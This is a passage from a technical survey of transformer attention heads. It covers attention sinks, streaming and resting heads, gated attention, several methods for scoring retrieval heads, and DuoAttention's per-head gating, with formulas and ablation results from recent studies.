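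Xiao and colleagues' StreamingLLM applies this mask to every head of a trained model. It numbers positions by their place in the cache, so no distance between tokens exceeds the cache length. Perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens, and the model generated each token up to 22.2 times faster than it did when recomputing the whole window at every step.

Perplexity can stay stable even if some heads are not streaming heads, because it is an average over all tokens and a model can predict most of them from nearby text. StreamingLLM cannot retrieve a fact from text it has deleted. StreamEval, the question-answering test introduced with StreamingLLM, places each answer 20 lines before its question, so the model never has to look far back. To find out whether a particular head needs distant text, one has to restrict that head's attention while the other heads keep full attention.

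### Local heads and resting heads

The streaming mask has almost no effect on two different kinds of head. Local heads attend to nearby tokens. They include previous-token heads, heads that join the pieces of a split word, and heads that follow grammatical links within a phrase. Resting heads put nearly all their weight on the sink and contribute almost nothing.

Previous-token heads and resting heads both concentrate their attention, like heads A and B in the earlier comparison. The weight on the first token would distinguish them, but only ablation shows whether a given head matters to the model's output. Removing a previous-token head can disable the induction heads that rely on it, while removing a resting head should change little.

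Resting can also be temporary. Yao and Wang (2025), in *Learn from the Past*, plotted the sink weight of one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over about 1,000 generated tokens and found that it swung repeatedly between high and low values. Their method for faster generation therefore checks at each step whether a head is resting. Induction heads also rest on the first token when there is nothing to copy. A head that rests throughout a short, unrepetitive text may therefore still be a retrieval head, because the text may contain nothing for it to retrieve.

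Sun and colleagues observed that heads with strong sinks otherwise attend mostly to tokens near the query, and they tested whether short-range prediction causes the sinks. They measured the sink ratio, the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on positions 1 to 4,096, the ratio was 46.0%. It fell to 13.0%, with the same perplexity, when the training loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096, and to 1.2% when the loss covered only positions 2,048 to 4,096. Sinks seem to form largely because they let a head with access to the whole text put little weight on most of it when only nearby words help with prediction.

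### Which heads are inactive?

If resting heads contribute almost nothing, one should be able to remove them. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of finding such heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Six of the scores are:

- the average weight on the first token
- the average entropy of the attention weights
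- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of the head's output

The other six divide each of these by its average over the heads in the same layer. For each input, the researchers zeroed the heads that a score marked as inactive, up to about 30% of the model, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

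Selecting heads by their weight on the first token allowed an average of 4.61% to be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other scores for each model raised this to 12.18%. The comparison somewhat favors the other scores, because the best of eleven was chosen after seeing the results. But one score, the average output length relative to the layer, ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13, while low entropy ranked first in none.

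Attention weights don't identify these heads because a head's output can also be small when it spreads its weight over many tokens whose value vectors are short or cancel out. The weight on the first token was an especially poor guide in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, where it allowed the removal of only 1.46% of heads, compared with 19.54% for relative output length. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at a first-token weight of just 0.077 to mark 15% of this model's heads as inactive on MMLU. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the threshold was 0.265 and the marked heads were in different layers. The thresholds for relative output length were much closer, at 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA.

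In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found attention weights more useful for identifying heads that can be removed. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing the heads with the highest first-token weight consistently made almost no difference to MMLU accuracy, except in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where it sometimes reduced accuracy. The two studies are compatible if heads with a high first-token weight can usually be removed with little effect, but so can many heads with a low one.

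Heads that are individually dispensable may still matter as a group. When Sok and colleagues pruned 25% of Llama-3.1-8B by sink weight, average accuracy on eight tests fell from 0.673 to 0.631 and perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. MMLU doesn't require a model to find facts in long documents, so a head that is inactive there could be essential in a needle-in-a-haystack test. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured inactivity on particular inputs, and the set of zeroed heads changed from one input to the next.

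A model can lose many of its resting heads but not the sink, the token those heads mostly attend to. Zeroing a resting head removes a contribution that was already small, whereas deleting the sink forces the head to write a large mixture of other tokens' values to the output.

### How much weight the first and latest tokens hold

Zan and colleagues measured how much attention weight falls on the first tokens and the recent window in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 69 billion parameters. They used 20 question-answering texts of 8,192 tokens each and averaged over all heads. For the last 2,048 positions of each text, the two regions together held about 83% of the weight, averaged across the model's 28 attention layers. The share settled at this level after about 5,000 tokens. They call this share the "streaming ratio", but it is a share of attention weight, not of heads.

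The average doesn't show how many streaming heads the model has. Every head might keep 83% of its weight in the two regions, in which case the streaming mask would remove 17% of the weight from every head. Or 83% of heads might keep all their weight there and the others none, in which case the mask would be nearly harmless for most heads. Averaging over positions also hides rare attention to distant tokens. A head that reads a distant fact at one position in a thousand has almost the same average as a head that never does, yet the answer may depend on that one position.

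The 83% figure also doesn't measure how much the first and latest tokens contribute to the heads' output. Much of that attention may fall on the sink, where the values are small, so distant tokens could contribute well over 17% of the output. Zan and colleagues' design always includes the first 16 tokens and the latest 1,024, and selects about as many again from the rest of the text.

### Models trained with learned sinks or gates

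If heads use the first token only to avoid writing anything, a model that offers them another way to do so should have no need for the sink. One option is to add a learned number $b$ for each head to the denominator of softmax:

$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{e^{z_{t,j}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{i\le t}e^{z_{t,i}}}$$

Here $z_{t,j}$ is the score of token $j$. The weights on real tokens sum to less than one, and the rest goes to a learned sink, which has no value vector. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the head's output equals ordinary attention over the real tokens multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. Ordinary sinks do the same when the first token's value is zero, so they effectively act as a gate that scales the head's output. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as models with a learned sink. Entropy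 and the effective number of tokens assume weights that sum to one, so for these models researchers have to rescale the weights or count the sink as a token.

Learned sinks only partly replace the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds first-token sinks in gpt-oss, particularly in the middle layers. It suggests that heads also use the first token to add a constant vector to the residual stream. A learned sink cannot do this because it has no value vector. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that, in a trial of the same design, the learned sink replaced the first token in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the learned sink out of their final model.

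Gated attention has a much stronger effect. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 before it reaches $W_O$:

$$o_t=W_O\Big(\sigma(W_g x_t)\odot\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{t,j}v_j\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token's vector, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They compared several versions of the gate in models with 15 billion parameters.

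| Gate | Average weight on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head and entry | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly vanishes only when the gate can close, acts on each head separately, and depends on the current token. This is strong evidence that sinks are a way to switch heads off. Sun and colleagues found the same in their own 7-billion-parameter models, where one gate per head reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4% with no change in perplexity. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) did not reproduce the effect, but its models had only about a million parameters, so it is weak evidence against the larger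 experiments.

The gate also weakens some patterns in the output more than others. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) put all features on the same scale and compared outputs before and after the gate in a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model. Patterns of variation that closely matched the attention on sink tokens kept 74% of their strength, compared with 94.5% for patterns that matched it weakly.

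Removing the sink made little difference to long-text performance at the models' training length of 32,000 tokens, where Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 79.8 on RULER and the ungated one 79.5. After they extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly when the position encoding changes, but they don't prove that this explains the gap.

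Among streaming heads, gating probably leaves local heads in place but makes resting heads harder to recognise. A closed gate silences a head wherever it attends, so the head no longer has to concentrate its weight on the first token. Its attention could be diffuse or fall on distant tokens while its output stays close to zero. Judged by its attention weight outside the streaming window, such a head would appear to need distant text, even though restricting it to the window would do no harm. This already matters for models in use. Kim and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next has adopted the gate, and Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 uses it in the layers that can attend to the whole text.

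## Retrieval heads, which find and use distant content

A head can attend to distant tokens without using them, so a test for retrieval has to connect the head's attention with what the model generates. In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed such a test and named the heads that pass it "retrieval heads". Researchers have since devised other tests, which often select different heads from the same model.

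### The retrieval score

Wu and colleagues use needle tests in which the model has to repeat the needle, for example a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. While the model generates its answer, they record which token each head attends to most. A head copies a generated token if it meets two conditions at that step:

1. The generated token occurs in the needle.
2. The head's most attended token lies inside the needle and is that same token.

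The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copies. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of those that head $h$ copies, the score is $|g_h|/|k|$. Suppose the needle has ten different tokens and the model repeats them all. A head whose attention peaks on the right token in nine of the ten steps scores 0.9. A head that follows the whole needle but always peaks one token too early scores 0.

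The score depends only on which token gets the most attention, so it doesn't measure how concentrated the attention is. A head gets full credit for putting 0.02 of its weight on the right token if every other token gets less, but no credit for putting 0.4 there if the attention sink gets 0.5. Even so, the score may favour concentrated heads. A head that spreads 0.6 of its weight evenly over a needle of twelve tokens gives each only 0.05, so it gets no credit if the first token in the context gets 0.06.

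Each head's final score is its average over the roughly 600 trials per model. Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if this average exceeds 0.1. The ranking of the top heads fluctuates over the first few trials and then settles. In Mistral-7B, using 100 needles instead of 10 didn't change which heads the test found.

### How many heads pass

They tested models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, most of them with 6 to 34 billion parameters. In each model, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Wu and colleagues add that only 0.1% to 0.8% of heads scored above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would therefore exclude most retrieval heads, which copy less than half of the needle.

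These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. Zhou and colleagues treated about 15% of heads as retrieval heads, and DuoAttention, which restricts what heads can attend to, finds a larger share than Wu and colleagues do. A head that scores zero on a test of verbatim copying may still retrieve content in ways the test can't detect.

### What happens when retrieval heads are masked

To test whether these heads are necessary, Wu and colleagues masked them in order of their scores and ran needle tests they hadn't used for detection. In a Llama-2-7B model extended to 80,000 tokens, masking the top 20 heads reduced the needle score to 63.6, compared with 94.7 when 20 random heads were masked. Masking about 50 heads, or 5% of the total, brought the score below 50 in every model they tested this way, while masking random heads again had a much smaller effect.

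When the first heads were removed, the model gave incomplete answers, mentioning the park but not the sandwich. As more were removed, it invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues suggest that each head holds only a piece of the needle, so the weaker heads can still recover part of it after the strongest are removed.

Unmasked models sometimes fail too. When they invent an answer, the retrieval heads attend mostly to the first token, just as induction heads do when there is nothing to copy. Attention is concentrated whether retrieval succeeds or fails, so low attention entropy can't distinguish the two. Attention to the first token also doesn't reveal the cause of the error, since the head may have failed to match the needle because earlier layers gave it a poor query.

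Wu and colleagues also masked heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on other tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for extractive question answering, where it gives F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | No masking | 50 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 retrieval heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive question answering | 55.7 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
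| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| MMLU, chain of thought | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |

Only the retrieval heads matter for the extractive questions, which ask about news articles too recent for the model to have memorised. MMLU answers come mainly from what the model learned in training, so disabling the retrieval heads hardly affects them when the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

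Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, depends on looking back at the question and at earlier steps. With retrieval heads masked, the model got prices and quantities wrong in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But masking 100 random heads also cut the GSM8K score by more than half, and on MMLU with chain of thought, the scores after masking retrieval heads and after masking random heads differed by only 4.5 points. This makes the evidence that retrieval heads have a special role weaker for reasoning than for extraction. GSM8K without chain of thought can't serve as a control, because the unmasked model gets only 2.5% right.

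Retrieval heads also matter when the relevant text is close by. In examples from Wu and colleagues, a model asked to paraphrase a single sentence wrote something almost unrelated when 100 retrieval heads were masked, but managed a recognisable paraphrase when 100 random heads were masked. The needle test uses long texts, but it detects copying, which can happen at any distance.

### Scoring what a head writes

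The retrieval score measures which tokens a head attends to but not what the head outputs. It also requires the attended token to be the answer, which rarely happens with NoLiMa's non-literal questions. Gema and colleagues found that the top head's score fell from 0.97 on literal needle tests to 0.03 on NoLiMa. Their own method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), measures how much a head's output raises the logit of the correct answer.

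The first step takes what the head writes from each position $j$ and projects it onto the answer token:

$$\phi_{t,j}=\alpha_{t,j}\;u_y^{\top}W_O v_j$$

Here $u_y$ is the vector by which the model computes the logit of the answer token $y$.

The second step compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a context of $N_t$ tokens,

$$\Delta_t=\sum_{j\in\text{needle}}\phi_{t,j}\;-\;\frac{n}{N_t-n}\sum_{j\notin\text{needle}}\phi_{t,j}.$$

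The factor in front of the second sum scales the contribution of the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3. An average stretch of 12 other tokens adds only 0.23, so the contrast is 4.47. Without the scaling, the contribution from the rest of the text would be about twelve times the needle's. The subtraction also cancels the contribution of a head that favours the answer equally from every position, perhaps because the word is common.

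The third step averages $\Delta_t$ over all answer tokens in the trials the model got right. A head's score can be negative, which means the head supports the answer mainly from outside the needle.

Gema and colleagues show that LOCOS and the older score approximately agree when the head copies what it reads, different tokens have nearly orthogonal vectors $u_y$, and attention is concentrated on one position. When attention is diffuse, LOCOS can add up many small contributions from the needle, whereas the older score registers only the peak. But LOCOS may underrate a head that gathers evidence from many places, because everything outside the needle counts against the head.

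### How much LOCOS improves on the older score

They tested the method on six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. After ranking the heads, they ablated the top ones and measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on 800 new NoLiMa trials. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Heads ablated | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Random heads, 5 to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |
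| Top 50 by the older score, from NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Top 50 by the older score, from literal needle tests | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by attention contrast only | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |

LOCOS reduced ROUGE-L to nearly zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. This ablation changes only where the heads attend, so the collapse suggests that they must attend selectively.

As a control, the attention-only row keeps the comparison between the needle and the rest of the text but replaces $\phi_{t,j}$ with the plain attention weight $\alpha_{t,j}$. On the same NoLiMa trials, this change alone lowers the result from 0.337 to 0.148. Much of the improvement in Qwen3-8B therefore comes from no longer requiring a matching token, and only the remaining 0.148 comes from measuring what heads write.

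The benefit of measuring the output also varies between models. It was large in Qwen3-32B, where ablating the top 50 heads left a score of 0.077 under LOCOS and 0.346 under the control. The two methods did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The control did better in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating 20 heads left a score of 0.369 under LOCOS and 0.118 under the control.

The reversal remains largely unexplained, but one possible cause is that LOCOS follows only the direct path from a head to the logits and ignores how later layers change the head's output. Gema and colleagues therefore added a learned linear correction for those layers. In Gemma-3-27B, the correction closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads, but when they ablated few, it selected heads whose removal did less damage.

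The result could be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, and removing them would lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. To test this, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which also strongly raise the answer's logit, but from text outside the needle. ROUGE-L stayed near its original value. Ablating the top heads left factual recall and simple arithmetic almost unharmed, so the damage isn't a general breakdown.

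Ablating the selected heads also reduced scores on the literal needle test in five of the six models, so these heads aren't specific to non-literal retrieval. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08. In the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models, however, ablating heads chosen by the older score reduced MuSiQue accuracy more.

The evidence is strongest for the heads as a group. When Gema and colleagues used activation patching to rank heads one at a time, the top ten shared only two heads with the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The texts were also short, at 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and would fit within the 8,192-token streaming window that Zhou and colleagues use. These experiments therefore identify heads that use relevant content, but don't show that these heads need distant content.

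### Do different tasks use the same heads?

A third way to find retrieval heads is to look at attention while the model reads the question, before it generates anything. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score each head by the attention that question tokens $q$ send to the relevant documents $D^*$:

$$\text{QRscore}_h=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\sum_{j\in D^*}\alpha_{t,j}$$

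QRHeads are the heads with the highest scores. A head's score rises with the total attention weight it places on the relevant document, so a head can spread its attention over a thousand relevant tokens and still rank highly. Scoring requires a label for which document is relevant, but not a written answer.

Only 8 of the top 32 QRHeads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, identified using 70 questions about long chat histories, were also among the top 32 heads by the older copying score. Removing the 32 QRHeads almost completely destroyed performance on the needle test. Removing the top 32 heads by the copying score did much less damage, even though they had been selected using that test. A head with a high copying score is therefore not necessarily among the most important, even for a copying task.

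QRHeads transfer fairly well between tasks. Zhang and colleagues used the attention of 16 heads to search chat histories for relevant passages and measured recall, the share of relevant passages found. Recall was 85.6% with QRHeads, 81.5% with heads chosen by the older score and 59.8% with random heads, compared with 73.2% when all heads were used. QRHeads chosen with ordinary search questions still reached 83.9%, and those chosen with needle tests reached 83.4%. Heads found in texts of 32,000 tokens did almost as well at 128,000 tokens as heads found in texts of 128,000 tokens. The selection was also fairly stable across three separate samples of search questions, as any two of the resulting lists of the top 64 heads shared at least 51.

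Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested more directly whether tasks share heads, according to the abstract of *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*. They built eight tasks that require extracting facts from American companies' annual reports and used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked query-focused heads on one task, ablated the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight. Within each model, ablating heads chosen on one task usually lowered accuracy on the others too. Restoring the heads' original outputs by activation patching recovered much or nearly all of the probability that the answer had lost, while restoring random or low-ranked heads did not.

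The results were much less consistent across models on which task's heads did the most damage when removed. After controlling for the number of heads removed, the damage in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another. The results were somewhat more consistent on which tasks were easily damaged, with 18% to 59% of the variation shared. This suggests that each model has a common pool of heads for extraction and that some extraction tasks are easily damaged whichever heads a model uses. All eight tasks involve the same type of document, so the results can't establish whether models also use the pool for very different tasks.

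Other evidence suggests limits to relying on one common set of retrieval heads. *PeekKV* (2026) reports that retrieval heads matter most on tasks dominated by recall, while on other tasks, other heads also play leading roles. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that the active retrieval heads change even from one generated token to the next, and that a fixed set can't fully replace these changing heads.

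Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, trained models to handle long texts, using either real or artificial data. Artificial data often strengthened largely the same retrieval heads as real data, and the more closely the heads matched, the better the models did. But models trained on artificial data usually still did worse than those trained on real data. The paper concludes that the right heads are necessary for good performance but not sufficient.

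### Heads that match words

*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what these heads look for while turning them into a search tool. The system stores compressed keys from a few retrieval heads when it first reads a document. When a question arrives, it runs the question through the model without the document and uses the heads' queries to select 2,048 tokens for the model to reread. In Llama-3.1-8B, it uses the 16 heads, out of 1,024, with the most attention from question tokens to the answer.

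The model relies on these heads. On a set of synthetic retrieval and question-answering tasks with 32,000 tokens of text, masking the 16 heads lowered its score from 82.5 to 54.4, while masking random sets of 16 heads from the same layers gave a median score of 79.3. Masking the top 64 lowered the score to 7.1, compared with a median of 48.2 for random sets.

Most of the 16 seem to be token-matching heads. On repeated random tokens, their average induction score was 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the other heads. Across all heads in the model, the induction score had a rank correlation of 0.70 with Ma and colleagues' detection score. In Mistral-7B the correlation was 0.45. The detected heads in Qwen2.5-7B attended to the matching token itself instead of the one after it. In Llama at least, retrieval heads overlap considerably with induction heads, though Wu and colleagues had distinguished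 the two.

These heads send only a small share of their attention to the match. When a word from the question also occurred in the document, the Llama heads sent 9% of that word's attention to the tokens right after its occurrences, compared with 0.4% for other heads. These figures come from an artificial setting that processes the question and document separately and ignores position when computing scores, so attention may be more concentrated in normal use.

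If the heads match words, they should fail when the question and the evidence have no words in common. Ma and colleagues say that the heads do miss such evidence, but their NoLiMa results are better than this would suggest:

| Method, with Llama-3.1-8B | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 9.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Separate neural search model | 20.7 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
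| Retrieval heads | 34.8 | 17.9 | 5.5 |
| Model reads the text itself | 31.7 | 15.5 | 1.4 |

At 8K tokens, the selection covers a quarter of the text, so it is fairly easy to include the needle. At 32K, it covers only 6%, but the heads still do far better than keyword search. At 128K, the heads rarely help, and the text is slightly too long for the model to process in full.

A likely explanation is that some of these heads match more than identical words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fuzzy" induction head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that handles rhymes. At the word "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", because its QK circuit matches the vowel sound. Its OV circuit then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages or pair opposites. A head of this kind could get a high induction score on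 random tokens and still find a needle by its meaning. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the NoLiMa results.

The heads have a clearer limit on multi-step questions. In one of Ma and colleagues' tasks, the value of a variable passes through a chain of five statements. The words in the question lead the heads to the first statement but not to the later ones, and Llama scored 35.8 at 128K tokens. The score rose to 98.8 when Ma and colleagues made sure that all five statements were among the 2,048 tokens, so the model could combine the evidence, but the heads had not found all of it.

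The methods may also pick out different stages of retrieval. Ma and colleagues' two strongest heads are in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the highest LOCOS scores in Qwen3-8B are in layers 29 to 34 of 36. Early heads could locate the relevant words, and later heads could turn them into an answer. This would help explain why the lists overlap so little, but these results come from different models, and LOCOS tends to favour late layers because it measures only direct effects on the logits.

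### Does a needle test describe a head's role in ordinary text?

HeadVis is a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across a broad sample of text. Luger and colleagues conclude from their own and earlier work that a head's behaviour on such a sample rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. This is a serious objection to the name "retrieval head", since most of the evidence for it comes from two narrow tasks, needle tests and question answering.

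One example is an early head that prior research had identified as measuring the width of a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one, but it also joins the pieces of split words and links the two tokens of years such as 1776. An experiment on line widths would have missed these last two behaviours. The description of the year behaviour was also slightly wrong, because the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

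However, all three behaviours involve tokens that are usually close together, so a streaming mask with a window of a few hundred tokens would probably leave them intact. The label "streaming head" describes only how much text a head needs, so it can be correct for a head with several functions. Calling a head a "retrieval head" is a stronger claim and easier to get wrong, because it specifies what the head does.

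A second example is less damaging to the idea of retrieval heads. Earlier work had found a head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, the examples that activated it most included no such questions. The head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, whether that is an answer, a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. The narrow test had revealed a special case of this more general function, which is close to what a retrieval head is supposed to do. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single function but aren't fully convinced.

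Their third example shows that the token a head attends to may not be the source of the information. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had already copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A head may therefore use distant content while attending to a nearby token, if another head has copied the content there. A method based only on attention weights would classify such a head as local.

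Masking experiments answer part of the objection. They show that a model needs certain heads for a certain kind of task, even if those heads do other things elsewhere. The transfer from chat histories to other searches, and between extraction tasks, also makes it unlikely that retrieval heads are merely a product of one artificial test. The objection is stronger for heads that score zero. Although a needle test can show that a head retrieves, a score of zero doesn't prove that it never does, because ordinary text may require kinds of retrieval that the test doesn't contain.

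Luger and colleagues examined only a few heads in detail, all from one model, and say that heads which often attend over long distances have received less study. Researchers can now examine many more, since Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia offers HeadVis for over 36,000 heads in 37 models. They could use it to see when the heads selected by a needle test become active in ordinary text, although for retrieval heads the sample would have to include long documents.

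## Sorting heads by what fails when their view is restricted

The methods in the previous section look for heads that fetch an answer. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) instead limits heads to the first and latest tokens and measures how much the model's output changes. It defines a retrieval head as one whose restriction changes the output significantly, and every other head as a streaming head. The definition doesn't depend on copying or attention weights, so retrieval heads in this sense may have concentrated or diffuse attention.

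### Training a gate for each head

DuoAttention restricts all heads together, each to a different degree. Every head gets a gate $g$, a number between 0 and 1 that mixes its output under full attention with its output under the streaming mask:

$$o_{\text{mixed}}=g\,o_{\text{full}}+(1-g)\,o_{\text{stream}}$$

In models with grouped-query attention, each group of query heads shares one gate. The procedure has five steps:

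1. Freeze the model's weights and set every gate to 1.
2. Hide ten random passkeys, each 32 words long, in a long passage from a book, and have the model repeat all ten at the end.
3. Run the model once with full attention and once with the mixed outputs. Compute the squared difference between the final hidden states at the passkey tokens of the answer.
4. Add a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the gates, and adjust the gates to reduce the total. Repeat for 2,000 steps.
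5. Choose a threshold. Heads with gates above it keep full attention, and the rest get the streaming mask.

The training mask keeps the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. Training adjusts only the gates, which are a few thousand numbers at most, so it takes several hours on eight GPUs.

Xiao and colleagues use passkeys because ordinary text rarely requires a model to look far back. When they trained the gates on ordinary next-word prediction instead, the resulting selection of heads did much worse at finding passkeys.

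At the start the mixed outputs equal the full ones, so the error is zero and only the penalty acts, pushing every gate down. A gate stops falling when lowering it further would add more error than it removes in penalty. Suppose that restricting one head completely would cause a squared error of $c$, that the change in the hidden state is proportional to $1-g$, and that the gates don't influence each other. The head then contributes $c(1-g)^2+0.05g$ to the total, which is smallest at $g=1-0.025/c$. The gate settles at 0.9 if $c$ is 0.25, at 0.5 if $c$ is 0.05, and at 0 if $c$ is 0.025 or less. In this simplified case, the order of the gate values reflects how much error restricting each head causes.

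### Why losing most of the weight can be harmless

Let $e$ be the share of a head's attention weight that falls on the tokens the mask drops. Let $\bar v_{\text{keep}}$ be the weighted average of the values at the kept tokens, and $\bar v_{\text{drop}}$ the weighted average at the dropped ones. Before multiplication by $W_O$, the head's output under full attention is

$$o_{\text{full}}=(1-e)\,\bar v_{\text{keep}}+e\,\bar v_{\text{drop}}.$$

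Under the mask, softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, so the output is simply $\bar v_{\text{keep}}$. Subtracting gives the change:

$$o_{\text{stream}}-o_{\text{full}}=e\,(\bar v_{\text{keep}}-\bar v_{\text{drop}}).$$

*Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding* (Ruiz Williams, 2026) states this identity and uses it to show that the change is at most $2e$ times as long as the longest value vector. If a head drops little weight, its output therefore changes little, unless its values are large. The output can also change very little when the head drops nearly all its weight, if the two averages are nearly equal. In DuoAttention, the gate multiplies this change by $1-g$.

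The four hypothetical heads with 1,000 visible tokens illustrate this. The window again holds the first 4 tokens and the latest 64. For simplicity, each value is a single invented number.

| Head | Dropped share $e$ | Kept average | Dropped average | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: previous token | 0.093 | 2 | 1 | 0.09 |
| B: first token | 0.093 | 0 | 1 | −0.09 |
| C: 700 back | 0.993 | 1 | 10 | −8.9 |
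| D: uniform, similar averages | 0.932 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.09 |
| D: uniform, different averages | 0.932 | 1 | 5 | −3.7 |

When the averages are similar, D loses 93% of its weight but its output changes no more than that of A, which loses 9%. When the averages differ, the same restriction changes D's output about forty times as much. Distinguishing the two versions of D requires looking at the values, because their attention weights are identical and so entropy, the Gini index and even the weight outside the window are the same for both.

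B's output under full attention is only 0.09, all of it from the dropped tokens. The mask removes this output entirely, but losing so little would hardly affect later layers.

The identity applies to one head with fixed inputs. If earlier layers are also restricted, those inputs change, and later layers may amplify a small change or dampen a large one. DuoAttention avoids calculating these effects by measuring the error at the end of the model.

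Ruiz Williams's experiments with Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, show that keeping most of the attention weight doesn't guarantee that the model can still retrieve a fact. Each head kept 97 tokens: the first one, the latest 64 and two blocks of 16 chosen for the current query. In a text of about 2,000 tokens, the kept tokens held between 89% and 95% of the weight in the three layers examined. In a separate test at that length, the model produced the first token of a hidden fact in 4 of 15 trials, compared with 9 of 15 under full attention. The samples are tiny, but the result fits the identity, since the missing 5% to 11% of the weight can fall on the tokens that the answer depends on.

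### How many heads needed full attention

Xiao and colleagues kept full attention for 25% of the heads in a Llama-2-7B model and 50% of the key-value heads in a Llama-3-8B model. Each head in the Llama-2 model has its own keys and values, while in the Llama-3 model four query heads share each set. On needle tests, both models did about as well as with full attention in every head. The Llama-3 model still found the needle in texts of more than a million tokens, although its gates had been trained on texts of at most 32,000 tokens.

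The results varied more on LongBench, a collection of 21 long-text tasks. StreamingLLM, in the last column, has the same memory budget but divides it evenly among the heads.

| Model | Full attention | DuoAttention | StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 50% budget | 40.08 | 40.21 | 32.26 |
| Llama-2-7B, 25% budget | 37.52 | 34.49 | 27.80 |

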